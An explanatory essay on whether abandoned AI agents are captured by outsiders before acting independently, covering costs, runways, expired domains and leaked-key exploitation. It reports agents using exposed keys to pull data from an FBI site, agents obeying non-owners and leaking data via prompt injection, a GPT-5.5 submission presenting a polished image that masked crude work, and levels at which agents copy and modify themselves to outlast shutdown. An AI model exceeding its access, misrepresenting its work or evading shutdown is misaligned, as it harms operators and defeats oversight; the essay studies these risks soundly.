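# Whether abandoned AI agents are captured before they act independently

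## What is an abandoned AI agent, and what would it mean to capture one?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks over many steps, with tools such as a browser, a command line, a mailbox or a payment account. Its operator is the person or organisation that set it running, pays for it and can direct or stop it. An agent is abandoned when its operator no longer watches, directs or claims it, but it still has working access or funds. It can keep sending messages and spending money for some time, because most of the services it relies on require only a valid password and a paid bill.

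People worry about abandoned agents for two reasons. An unsupervised agent might start doing things nobody asked for, or even keep itself running indefinitely. Or someone or something else might take control of it first, such as a thief who wants the money, a speculator who wants the name, a researcher who wants to switch it off, or another AI agent. The order matters because an agent controlled by a criminal is a more familiar problem than one that runs itself. There is little direct evidence on abandoned agents. Researchers have mostly studied agents still in use, or other things that people leave behind online.

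### The parts of an agent

A laboratory experiment from early 2026 illustrates what someone would leave behind by abandoning an agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. Each agent used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, tools, a schedule and chat channels. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, rented from a cloud company, with 20 gigabytes of storage. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), and two used Claude Opus, which Anthropic offers only as a hosted service. The agents had accounts on the chat platform Discord and mailboxes with ProtonMail. Each agent could edit the text files that held its personality, operating instructions and memories.

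OpenClaw also has a timer that starts a new turn every thirty minutes by default, with a prompt to work through a checklist and deal with whatever needs attention. An agent with a timer like this can keep running without anyone talking to it.

The parts sit with different companies and people, so they do not all fail together when the operator goes.

| Part | Who holds it | After the operator disappears |
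|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider, if hosted; anyone with a copy, if open-weight | Hosted access lapses when the credit runs out or the provider retires the model; a downloaded copy persists |
| Machine | A cloud host, or whoever owns the hardware | A rented machine lapses when payment stops; an owned one runs until someone switches it off |
| Credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) | The agent's machine; the service that issued them can cancel them | Persist until they expire or the issuer cancels them; open to anyone with a copy |
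| Domain name | A registrar, for a fixed term | Lapses at the end of the term, then becomes open to any buyer |
| Mailbox and public accounts | A mail provider or platform | Persist under the platform's rules; a mailbox on the agent's own domain goes with the domain |
| Prepaid credit | The company that sold it | Persists until the agent or someone else spends it |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Whoever has its private key | Persists with no end date; anyone can pay money in |
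| Memory and standing instructions | The machine's disk, plus any backups | Persist as long as the disk does; open to anyone who can write to it |

OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* says that sessions, memory files, settings and logins stay on the machine that runs the agent, although model providers receive the messages sent to them and chat platforms keep their own copies. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents that uses OpenClaw as its test case, adds that OpenClaw stores its keys and tokens on that machine in plain text. OpenClaw's documentation now also lists a local database for logins, so the file may differ between versions, but it is still on the same machine. Anyone who can read that disk therefore has the credentials, and anyone who can write to it can change what the agent does from then on.

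Names are more scattered, and whether they expire depends on where the operator registered them. A domain is effectively rented, but an identity token on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs, need not expire. ERC-8004, a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, gives an agent an identity token that its owner can transfer like any other token. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a transfer clears the agent's registered payout address, so a buyer would get the name without the old wallet.

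Some evidence of this uneven ageing comes from online collectives rather than agents. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) covers 16,427 decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members vote on shared decisions and funds through a blockchain. Most were still active, in that 14,335 had put forward a proposal within the past year. Only 622 gave a website, and only 183 of those websites still worked. A dead website does not always mean an expired domain, but agents seem likely to age in a similar way, losing the parts that need renewal while the parts on the blockchain remain.

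A hypothetical agent watches prices and trades on them. It has a rented server, a key to a hosted model, a mailbox on its own domain, a cryptocurrency wallet and a public account. When its operator stops logging in, the agent has $900 of prepaid credit, costs $15 a day to run, and has 200 days left on its domain registration.

### How operators disappear

Agents are often abandoned simply because their operator changed jobs. According to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, if the employee responsible for an agent leaves and the company has not set up notifications, Microsoft's identity system automatically transfers responsibility to that employee's manager without telling the manager. The agent keeps its permissions and still has an owner on record, but nobody is watching it.

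Microsoft calls an agent "ownerless" when the employee who created it has left, and *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) announced a dashboard for finding, blocking and deleting such agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator can also give certain kinds of agent a new owner, who gets full editing rights and the files the previous owner uploaded. So administrators can usually still control an ownerless agent inside a company, and reassigning it ends the abandonment. Reassignment isn't capture, because the administrator isn't an outsider. The agent is exposed until someone looks for it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says that a company retiring an agent should delete its identity, invalidate all its credentials and remove it from every access list, because failing to do so leaves a lasting way in.

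Private operators have no administrator behind them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) lists three ways an agent on a blockchain can lose its human: the owner dies, the owner loses the keys, or the owner is a DAO whose members drift away. The paper is speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the mechanism it describes is real. Keys don't expire when their owner dies, and a wallet looks the same whether its owner is dead or asleep. The agent freezes when the wallet can't pay for its next transaction, and anyone can restart it by adding funds, even decades later.

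That last point holds only for an agent whose upkeep is paid for entirely through the blockchain. The price-watching agent runs on an ordinary rented server, and if the bill goes unpaid long enough, the host will probably delete the disk. Adding money to the agent's wallet would not bring it back after that. Dissolved companies tend to leave behind agents of this mixed kind, with a payment card that no longer works, some unspent credit and keys that are still valid. Lost keys complicate the definition because the owner may be alive, watching the agent and wanting it back. It is probably best to count such an agent as abandoned once the owner gives up.

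An abandoned agent has nobody with a recognised power to stop it, so an agent that outlives its owner is not necessarily abandoned. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) sketches agents that people would set up to act after their death. The owner signs a will, which is separate from the agent's memory and its replaceable model. The owner can revise or revoke the will while alive, but nobody can change it after the owner's death. The money then passes to the agent instead of an heir. The will also names who may terminate the agent, such as a group of descendants, a court or a community vote.

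A dormant agent, meaning one that is still enabled but has not run recently, is not necessarily abandoned. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), the head of the security company Token Security discusses its finding that 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" in organisations have never been used, although their credentials still work. The company has a commercial interest in the problem, and the figure does not show how many of those chatbots still have someone responsible for them. It does suggest that idle agents with working credentials are common.

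Public registries are an even poorer guide to abandonment. Xiong and colleagues examined more than 170,000 agents registered under ERC-8004 on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file with at least one live address for reaching the agent. Most of the rest look like placeholders that never became agents, rather than abandoned agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description file, and nearly half had arrived in bulk registrations. An active agent can also be abandoned. One with a half-hourly timer and money in its account may be busier than most agents that have an attentive owner.

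### Stripping, steering and full takeover

Capture means that an outsider gains the use of an abandoned agent or its assets. This captor may be a criminal, a speculator, a defender or another AI agent. Captors can want different things from the same agent, and the three forms of capture differ in how much of the agent the captor needs.

Stripping is taking an agent's money, keys, accounts or computing power without directing the agent itself. Somebody who copies the price-watching agent's wallet key and empties the wallet has stripped it, though the agent may keep watching prices with nothing to trade. An agent's reputation can also be taken. In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left its database exposed, including the keys agents used to post. Okta's *Agents run amok* explains that an outsider with such a key could have posted as somebody else's popular agent, for example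 to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency. The agent itself would not have been involved. Moltbook's agents were mostly new and in use, and the company secured the database after at least two parties reported the problem.

Steering means getting an agent to follow an outsider's instructions without taking its machine or keys. The usual method is prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, an outsider could email the price-watching agent and persuade it to buy a worthless token. Shapira and colleagues saw their agents comply with people who were not their owners, disclose sensitive information to them and, in some cases, lose partial control of their systems. The same agents refused other requests, including one for help forging emails. Their owners were close by and could notice and repair the damage,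 whereas nobody reads an abandoned agent's log. The effect can also last. *ASTELD* points out that an injected instruction that reaches the personality or memory files will shape every later session.

Full takeover means controlling the agent's machine, keys and instructions. Somebody who obtained the login for the account that rents the price-watching agent's server could read its keys, rewrite its instruction files and lock everyone else out. Hu and Fangting imagine bounty markets in which whoever "refunds, re-keys, wins the vote" becomes the owner of an ownerless agent. But putting money back into a frozen agent only restarts it on its old instructions, without giving the funder the control that replacing its keys would.

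The distinction matters for design. Some agents keep their keys inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. Such an agent would be hard to strip by copying its keys, but it might still be quite easy to steer because it has to read text from strangers.

### Two senses of acting independently

Whether abandoned AI agents are captured before they act independently depends a great deal on which sense of "acting independently" we use, a weak one or a strong one.

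In the weak sense, acting independently means committing an unsanctioned act, a single action that no human asked for or allowed. Agents with attentive operators already do this. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents searched the web for exposed keys and used them to pull data from an FBI statistics site. An agent that keeps trading after its operator dies is not acting independently in this sense, because a human told it to trade. Neither is a steered agent, which does what its captor asked. These cases can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

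In the strong sense, an agent acts independently when it is self-sustaining, meaning that it pays for and renews its own operation without a human. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels leading to this.

- Level 1 is a tool-using agent that depends on a sponsor. The sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the means of payment, and can end the agent by stopping the process or revoking its credentials.
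- Level 2 is an agent that controls its own funds and breaks even. Over some period its expected revenue E(R) must at least cover its costs: E(R) ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries). Inference is the cost of running the model, and retries are the waste from failed attempts. The agent still depends on one host or account, so whoever shuts that down stops it, however rich it is.
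- Level 3 is an agent that can rent new machines, copy its keys and memory across and resume there. It persists as a line of copies if new ones start faster than others can take them down.
- Level 4 adds self-modification. The agent revises its own strategies and code, tests the changes and deploys them, and so keeps going when platforms or markets change.

Level 1 is enough for unsanctioned acts. An agent with a browser and a few passwords can do something its operator never wanted, and most abandoned agents would have both. Self-sustaining operation starts at Level 2, and it becomes difficult for a single company to end only at Level 3.

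Losing its operator does not move an agent up this scale, but at Level 1 it removes the person who could most easily have stopped the agent. The host or model provider can still stop it, or its credit can run out. In the meantime the agent may do very little. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents hardly ever used the timer to pursue a goal over time, and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. However, the timers were unreliable during the study, and newer models may well behave differently.

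The price-watching agent is near the boundary between Levels 1 and 2. It already has a wallet and a way of earning. To cross it, the agent would have to make an average of at least $15 a day from its trades and turn the money in its wallet into credit with the companies that run its server and its model.

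## How long does an agent keep running after its operator disappears?

An unattended agent keeps running until its money runs out or it loses something else it needs, such as a valid password or the model it runs on. Money is the easiest of these to calculate. An agent's runway is the time it can keep running on the money and access it already has. As far as money goes, that is:

runway = funds ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

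The price-watching agent costs $15 a day to run, so with no income its $900 of credit lasts 900 ÷ 15 = 60 days. If it could spend its earnings on its bills, the credit would last 90 days with earnings of $5 a day and 900 days with earnings of $14 a day.

The daily cost depends heavily on how often the agent wakes. Suppose it uses Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on public sale. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, where a token is a word or part of one. If the agent reads 20,000 tokens of instructions, memory and prices each time it wakes, and writes 1,000, it spends 20 cents. Waking every half hour would cost $9.60 a day. The other $5.40 might pay for its server and data.

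| How often the agent wakes | Model cost per day | Total cost per day | Runway on $900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | $0.20 | $5.60 | 161 days |
| Every half hour | $9.60 | $15.00 | 60 days |
| Every minute | $288.00 | $293.40 | 3 days |

An error loop, in which a tool fails and the agent keeps retrying with nobody there to notice, can produce something like the bottom row. A spending limit would slow the loss if the operator set one before leaving. A cheaper model helps less than one might expect if the agent runs continuously. Qu and colleagues cite a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour for one such model, MiniMax M2.5, and at that rate $900 lasts just over five weeks.

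The $900 is probably split across accounts. If $300 is with the model provider and $600 covers the server and data, the agent loses access to the model after 31 days, but the server runs for 111. For the 80 days in between, the agent does nothing while its keys remain on a running server. Its domain registration expires after 200 days, so an agent can stop acting months before its accounts and domain lapse.

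Money in the agent's wallet keeps the agent running longer only if the agent can spend it on these bills. Some companies that sell model access or cloud computing take cryptocurrency. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* mentions one, Venice.ai, that sells access to open-weight models without requiring an account. But if the operator used a bank card to sign up with an ordinary host, the agent would have to find a new host before it could use its own money.

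### Stopping with money left

Many agents charge a card instead of drawing on prepaid credit, and can keep running for as long as the card works. A private operator's card stops working when it expires or when the bank learns that the operator has died. When an employee leaves a company, payments may continue, because the employer still pays the platform's bill. If a payment fails, hosts commonly send reminders, which the missing operator doesn't read, and suspend the server before deleting its disk. The grace period varies by company.

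An agent's credentials can stop working even when its bills are paid. Some expire on a fixed date, while others renew automatically until the service requires a human to log in again. An agent could lose access to its mailbox this way but continue its other work.

Providers also retire old models, and requests to those models then fail. An operator can fix this in a few minutes by changing the model's name in a settings file. An abandoned agent probably can't, even if it has permission to edit that file, because it needs a working model to read the error message. An agent avoids this problem if its software switches automatically to a second model or if it runs on a downloaded open-weight model.

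If a website or data feed changes instead, the model still works and may either find its way around the change or misinterpret it. If the price feed started quoting in euros instead of dollars, the agent might trade at a loss for weeks without any error message. Qu and colleagues describe a similar problem in long tasks generally, where agents treat their own earlier output as fact, so a small early mistake can spread through everything that follows. An agent can therefore use up its whole runway while doing its job worse and worse.

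Companies can also cut an agent off deliberately. Qu and colleagues count account suspensions, limits on request rates and policy changes among the main risks to agents already in use. Hu and Rong (2025) report in *Spore in the Wild* that the social network X limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and requires any account that posts through the developer interface to keep a verified phone number on record. If X asked an abandoned agent to confirm that number again, its operator would not be there to respond.

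Agents on a blockchain are harder to cut off, but they depend on companies too. Hu and Fangting point out that the issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency) can freeze an agent's money, and that trading sites can delist it.

### Agents that wait

A dormant agent is much less likely to run out of money. It doesn't call a model, so its daily cost is close to zero, particularly on a company platform where it has no server of its own. It could last almost indefinitely by the runway formula.

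The best available evidence on how many agents are in this state comes from the security company Arrakis, in a press release titled *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (Hackread, 2026). According to *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026), Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks and measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180.

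About a quarter of the dormant agents had a webhook, a web address that starts the agent when it receives a request. These webhooks would accept unsigned requests, which carry no proof of who sent them, from outside the organisation. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could start the agent with all its stored access. Arrakis also found that 19% of agents had keys and tokens that never expire embedded in their configurations.

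Arrakis has a commercial interest in the problem, and its customers may not be typical of other companies. Some of the idle agents are working as intended. An agent that prepares a quarterly report can go 60 days without running. However, quarterly schedules can't explain the 44% that had been idle for 180 days. A few of those may be for annual jobs or emergencies, but most have probably fallen out of use.

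An unused agent may still have an owner. Arrakis measured when agents last ran, not whether anyone was responsible for them. Its chief executive, Tal Baron, told Pogorelec that nobody removes unused agents because "in most companies nobody owns it". He may well be right, but these measurements can't confirm it.

A dormant agent can be useful to itself or anyone else only while its credentials work. If dormant agents resemble other agents, around a fifth have keys that will still work years from now unless somebody cancels them. The rest will gradually lose access as their keys expire. If an outsider starts an agent that has been dormant for a long time, its model may also no longer be available, and the outsider will then get an error message.

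### Agents that pay their own way

Once an agent meets the break-even condition of Qu and colleagues, its runway no longer has a fixed end. It can still go broke, though, because income varies. If its income only just matches its costs on average, it will eventually hit a losing streak long enough to empty its account. If it earns a little more than it spends, it may survive for good, and its chances depend on its reserves. For daily results that vary independently around a steady average, a standard approximation is:

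chance of ever running out ≈ exp(−2 × average daily surplus × funds ÷ variance of daily results)

If the price-watching agent has $900 and an average surplus of $1 a day, with a standard deviation of $50 a day, it has about a 49% chance of eventually going broke. With an average surplus of $5 a day, the chance is about 3%.

It is harder to say whether real agents can earn more than they spend. Qu and colleagues complain that few tests measure both earnings and spending. In April 2026, they cited a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, as a sign that agents were far from earning a living.

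That figure is now badly out of date. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

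The benchmark's 240 projects are worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, or an average of about $583 each. If clients paid only for acceptable work, an agent's expected earnings per attempt would be roughly $583 times its success rate. The Center for AI Safety let agents spend up to $50 on each project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

| Model | Success rate | Expected earnings per project | Spending limit per project |
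|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $48 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $92 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $241 | Not reported |

If Fable 5.2 also needs at most $150 per project, it would make about $90 per attempt on average, whereas Fable 5 could lose almost $60. The price-watching agent's $900 would pay for six attempts at $150 each. At Fable 5.2's success rate, it would have about a 4% chance of failing all six and running out of money, compared with 36% at Fable 5's rate.

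These estimates are probably too favourable. An agent may succeed mostly on the cheaper projects. Agents in the benchmark are also given their commissions, whereas a freelancer has to find clients and often prove their identity. And if many agents could do the work for $150, clients would soon stop paying $583 for it. On the other hand, many attempts will have cost less than their spending limits.

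An unattended agent also has nobody to check its work before a client sees it. An AI judge tested by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. An agent that relied on its own judgment of its work would probably deliver a lot that clients refuse, and after enough refusals it could lose its account.

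In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, which is another reason for caution.

But Qu and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need to be employable to keep running. It only has to make a profit in some narrow line of work, perhaps only some of the time. They cite a developer's LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, nearly twice what the price-watching agent costs to run, although this comparison leaves out the cost of writing the posts. One good week is also weak evidence that the income would last.

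### What happened in Spore.fun

Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024, comes closer to a field trial. Its developers, Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, set up agents that each ran inside a TEE and had to pay for it from their own treasuries. To raise money, an agent launched a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose value rests mainly on online attention, and promoted it on X. If the coin's total valuation reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If it had not done so within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent destroyed itself and its remaining money went into a common treasury.

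Hu and Rong followed the agents' posts and transactions and interviewed the developers. The original agent had two descendants in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. All 13 were dead by 18 May 2025, but the original was still running after almost five months, with $114,072 in its wallet. At the price-watching agent's $15 a day, that would last nearly 21 years. Hu and Rong don't give the Spore agent's running costs, and the balance could lose most of its value quickly if much of it was in the agent's own coin.

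The offspring had short lives partly because of the rules. An agent with a two-week deadline may die while it still has money, so we can't tell from its death how long it could have lasted otherwise. But the agents also faced a serious outside threat from traders and automated programs known as snipers, which watched the wallets that funded new launches and bought up each coin the moment it appeared. This left little for ordinary buyers and drained the money the new agent needed. Hu and Rong report that snipers wiped out an entire early generation.

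The developers responded by spreading the next launches across seven candidate coins and keeping the one that snipers had affected least. Legitimate buyers complained, so they instead launched candidates at random, dropped any with suspicious early purchases, and announced the address only once trading looked normal. An abandoned agent would have nobody to write these patches. The Spore.fun agents were never abandoned, and their developers kept a switch that could shut down any of them.

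The agents earned their money from bursts of speculation in their coins, not from useful work. Qu and colleagues consider agents of this kind fragile because most have only one source of income, and a platform can cut it off by changing its rules. Still, a single payment can fund an agent for years. Hu and Rong mention Terminal of Truths, an agent created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, which obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. That would keep the price-watching agent running for nine years.

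### Which agents last

An abandoned agent that wakes every half hour on a rented server will probably stop within weeks or a few months, unless its operator left it a lot of money or someone's card is still being charged. Most privately run agents are probably like this. An error loop could stop one within days.

Agents on company platforms can last for years, because they cost almost nothing while idle and the employer pays for the platform anyway. An expired key or a retired model is more likely to disable them than an unpaid bill. An agent that runs entirely on a blockchain can last even longer, frozen until somebody adds funds.

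To stay active for years, an agent needs either a reliable surplus or a lot of capital. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* proposes an endowment from which the agent spends no more than the yield. At a yield of 4% a year, an agent that costs $15 a day would need about $137,000. Few operators will leave that much behind, but the surviving Spore.fun agent had most of that amount after five months. Fable 5.2's freelance results suggest that an agent might also earn that much by working, if it could find clients and keep its accounts open.

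## How fast are expired and exposed resources taken over?

The price-watching agent runs out of money after about two months, with 140 days left on its domain registration. Some of its keys may work for even longer. Outsiders could take over any of these resources, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly they do so after an agent is abandoned. The closest measurements concern expired domain names, keys published by mistake, and malware that its controllers have abandoned. In each case, outsiders take some things within seconds or minutes and leave others alone for months or years.

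### Expired domain names

A .com domain that nobody renews normally becomes available 80 days after it expires. Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2016), in *WHOIS Lost in Translation*, set out the usual sequence:

- For up to 45 days there is a grace period. The registry, which is the company that runs .com, renews the name automatically, and the registrar, which is the shop that sold it, can cancel that renewal without paying for it. The old owner can usually still renew. Some registrars keep the website and email working during this time and others don't.
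- Then comes a 30-day redemption period. The name stops working, but the old owner can still get it back, usually for a higher fee.
- For the last 5 days the name is pending deletion and the old owner can no longer rescue it. After that, anyone can register it.

The price-watching agent's registration expires on day 200, so its name would normally become available on day 280. It would probably become available a day or two earlier, because registrars tend to cancel shortly before the 45-day grace period ends to avoid paying for another year. Lauinger and colleagues saw the steepest rise in re-registrations 78 and 79 days after expiry. A few registrars seem to skip the grace period and delete names on the expiry date, which would free the agent's name around day 235.

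A registrar can also sell the name before the registry deletes it. *Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) reports that GoDaddy charged a higher renewal fee from the 19th day after expiry and put the name up for auction from the 26th. The old owner could still stop the sale by renewing, which the operator of an abandoned agent won't do. A name sold this way keeps its original creation date, so other people can hardly tell that it has changed hands. GoDaddy may have changed its schedule since, but under that schedule bidding for the agent's name would open on day 226.

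If the agent's $900 is split between its model and its server as before, its last months look like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 31 | The model credit runs out and the agent stops acting |
| 111 | The money for the server runs out |
| 200 | The domain registration expires |
| 226 | The registrar may start to auction the name |
| 235 | The name comes free, if the registrar skipped the grace period |
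| 245 | The grace period ends and the name stops working, if it hasn't already |
| 275 | The old owner loses the last chance to restore the name |
| 280 | Anyone can register the name |

All of this holds only if nobody pays for a renewal. Many registrars automatically renew domains by charging a card on file, so a card that still works would delay the later dates by a year.

The agent has long since stopped by day 280, so a buyer would get its domain name and any mail still arriving there, but not a working agent. But the surviving Spore.fun agent had enough money to last for years, and an agent like that could lose its domain while still running, unless it could log in to the registrar and renew the name itself.

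Most expired domain names go a long time without a new owner. Lauinger and colleagues compared daily lists of active names between August 2015 and June 2016 and looked up the ones that disappeared. They tracked 7.4 million names ending in .com, .net, .org, .biz and .name. After excluding those that had disappeared for reasons other than expiry, they analysed 6.5 million names. By the end of the study, new owners had registered 16.5% of them.

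That figure is a little low as an estimate of what happens over a fixed period, because the researchers followed some names for ten months and others for only three. They corrected for this with survival analysis, which estimates

S(t) = Pr[T > t]

where T is the number of days between a name's expiry and its re-registration. S(t) is therefore the share of names still unclaimed after t days. For .com, S(300) was about 0.8, so about 20% of names had a new owner within 300 days of expiring. About as many went in the first 80 days as in the following 270, and most of the early ones went right at the end of the 80 days.

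This early spike comes from drop-catching, which is registering an expired name the moment the registry deletes the old registration. Specialised companies take orders from customers in advance and then flood the registry with requests. The registry for .com helps them by publishing lists of the names it is about to delete. The 2017 study by Lauinger and colleagues covered more than 4 million names deleted over four weeks in 2016. They found that new owners took 10% of .com names on the day of deletion. For .org, more than half of the same-day registrations happened within 30 seconds. Drop-catch companies made at least 80% of all attempts to register a domain, and nearly all of these attempts failed.

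Lauinger, Buyukkayhan and colleagues (2018) timed re-registrations more precisely in *From Deletion to Re-Registration in Zero Seconds*. They collected the names of 4.6 million .com domains due for deletion over eight weeks in early 2018, and looked each one up again at least eight weeks later. The registry doesn't publish exact deletion times, so they had to infer them. They worked out that the registry deletes names roughly in order of when each registration was last updated. When re-registration times are plotted in that order, the earliest form a steadily rising line, and a name on the line must have been re-registered about as soon as it became available. New owners took 9.5% of the deleted names with a delay of zero seconds, 11.2% by the end of the same day and 13% within 24 hours.

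The hazard rate, meaning the chance per day that someone takes a name that is still free, therefore drops steeply. It is about 10% on the day of deletion. If a further 10% of names go over the next 220 days, the average hazard for that period is

1 − (0.8 ÷ 0.9)^(1/220) ≈ 0.05% per day

which is about 200 times lower. If it stayed at that level, half of the names left over after the first day would still be free three and a half years later.

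This doesn't mean that any particular name gets safer as time passes. Buyers take the names they want immediately, so most of the rest are names that nobody wanted. Age is one sign that a name is wanted. Lauinger and colleagues found that .com names registered for at least nine years were about three times as likely to get a new owner as names that lapsed after their first year. Most agents are young, and so are most of their domains. If the price-watching agent's name is a year or two old and few sites link to it, the chance that someone takes it on day 280 is probably below 10%.

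The new owner is also more likely to be a speculator than a criminal. Most of the drop-caught names in the 2017 study ended up showing only advertisements. In the 2018 study, fewer than 0.5% of the names that new owners registered within 24 hours later appeared on Google's list of dangerous websites, although that list would miss an owner who quietly read the previous owner's email.

These measurements are eight to eleven years old, and the shares may well have changed. They also leave out names that registrars auctioned before deletion, so the total number that changed owners was higher. A language model could now search a day's deletions, typically around 100,000 names in .com, for traces of an agent or an unclaimed account. That might create demand for names that no human speculator would have noticed.

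### Leaked keys

Outsiders can use a key on an abandoned agent's server only if they can read the file that holds it. The tests below all start with a key that is already public or that a server sends to anyone who requests it, so they show how quickly thieves act after a leak but not how likely an abandoned agent's key is to leak.

An agent's key could leak if its operator copied its settings into a public code repository before leaving, or if a misconfigured server exposes the settings file on the web. The agent itself may also reveal the key, as some agents in *Agents of Chaos* disclosed other sensitive information. The server or the agent could leak the key at any time during the agent's life, and after abandonment nobody is there to install security updates or notice the mistake.

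How quickly outsiders use a leaked key depends heavily on where it leaks. Clutch Security, which sells protection for such keys, left keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, on a range of websites to see when outsiders would use them. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) gives the results. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a similar test by another company, Cybenari, and lists the fastest time for each place.

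| Where the key was | Clutch Security | Cybenari |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code) | Minutes | 127 seconds |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Hours | 119 seconds |
| npm (JavaScript packages) | Never used | Under 60 seconds |
| Docker Hub (packaged software) | Minutes | 6.9 days |
| Pastebin (text snippets) | Hours | 50 minutes |
| GitLab, Stack Overflow, Reddit | 1 to 5 days | Not listed |
| An ordinary web server | Not tested | 47 hours |

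The two tests agree about GitHub but disagree about npm and Docker Hub. I suspect that outside GitHub the result depends on whether one or two particular scanners are running that week. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys, saw a similar difference when it planted decoys on three code-hosting sites. The decoy on GitHub was used 43 times in an hour and the one on GitLab twice, while nobody used the one on Bitbucket for 48 hours.

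People find keys exposed on GitHub quickly because GitHub publishes a live feed of every change to its public code. Anyone can watch this feed, and both security companies and thieves search it for text that looks like a key.

Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes placing AWS keys in 75 private GitHub repositories and making each one public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The first outsider used a key after 6 minutes, and most first visits came at around 8 minutes. No outsider reached the 15 repositories that were public for only a minute. Copied keys still worked after a repository was made private again, and 38 of the 139 recorded uses happened then.

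Nearly all of these uses were harmless in themselves. One operation made 126 of the 139, and it only checked repeatedly for a day that the keys still worked. Only one visitor went further, listing the machines and databases in the account behind the key. Codatus sells alerts about this kind of exposure, so it has an interest in the result, but Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* gives similar timings. Entro leaked working AWS keys with limited permissions, and the first attempt to use them came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest.

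Checking a key doesn't count as stripping here, because the thief hasn't used it to take anything. But a thief who checks a key and saves it can strip the account later, as long as the key still works.

Some tests report even shorter times because they start timing later. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) covers five days in May 2026, during which a decoy AI server offered AWS keys to anyone who found the right file. In six cases thieves first used a key between 30 and 105 seconds after reading it, and four of the six took less than 90 seconds. A seventh took 37 minutes, perhaps because the key was waiting in a queue. In several cases one machine read the key and another, on a different network, used it far too quickly for a person to be involved at each step.

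The 90 seconds start when a thief reads the key, not when the server exposes it. Thieves used only two of the six planted keys, both from a file called .env, where programs conventionally keep their passwords and keys. The other four were in less usual places. Cybenari's figure of 47 hours for a key on a web server is probably a better guide to how long it takes a thief to first find an exposed file, although it is a single result.

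Thieves have started to look for AI keys in particular. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes decoy servers that gave out 52 sets of AWS keys over six days in August and September. Twice, a thief tried a stolen key on Amazon's AI model service within ten seconds, requesting the cheapest model. The thief's software also requested the settings files of AI coding tools such as Claude and Cursor, and files that hold OpenAI and Anthropic keys. An agent that stores its keys in plain text, as OpenClaw does according to *ASTELD*, has the kind of file this software requests, but the software could get it only if the file were reachable from the web.

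LLMjacking is the use of stolen keys or exposed servers to run language models at someone else's expense. A thief may not need a key if an agent runs its own open-weight model on a server without a password. According to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, attackers find such servers through search engines that catalogue internet-connected machines, and start trying to use them within hours after they appear in the results.

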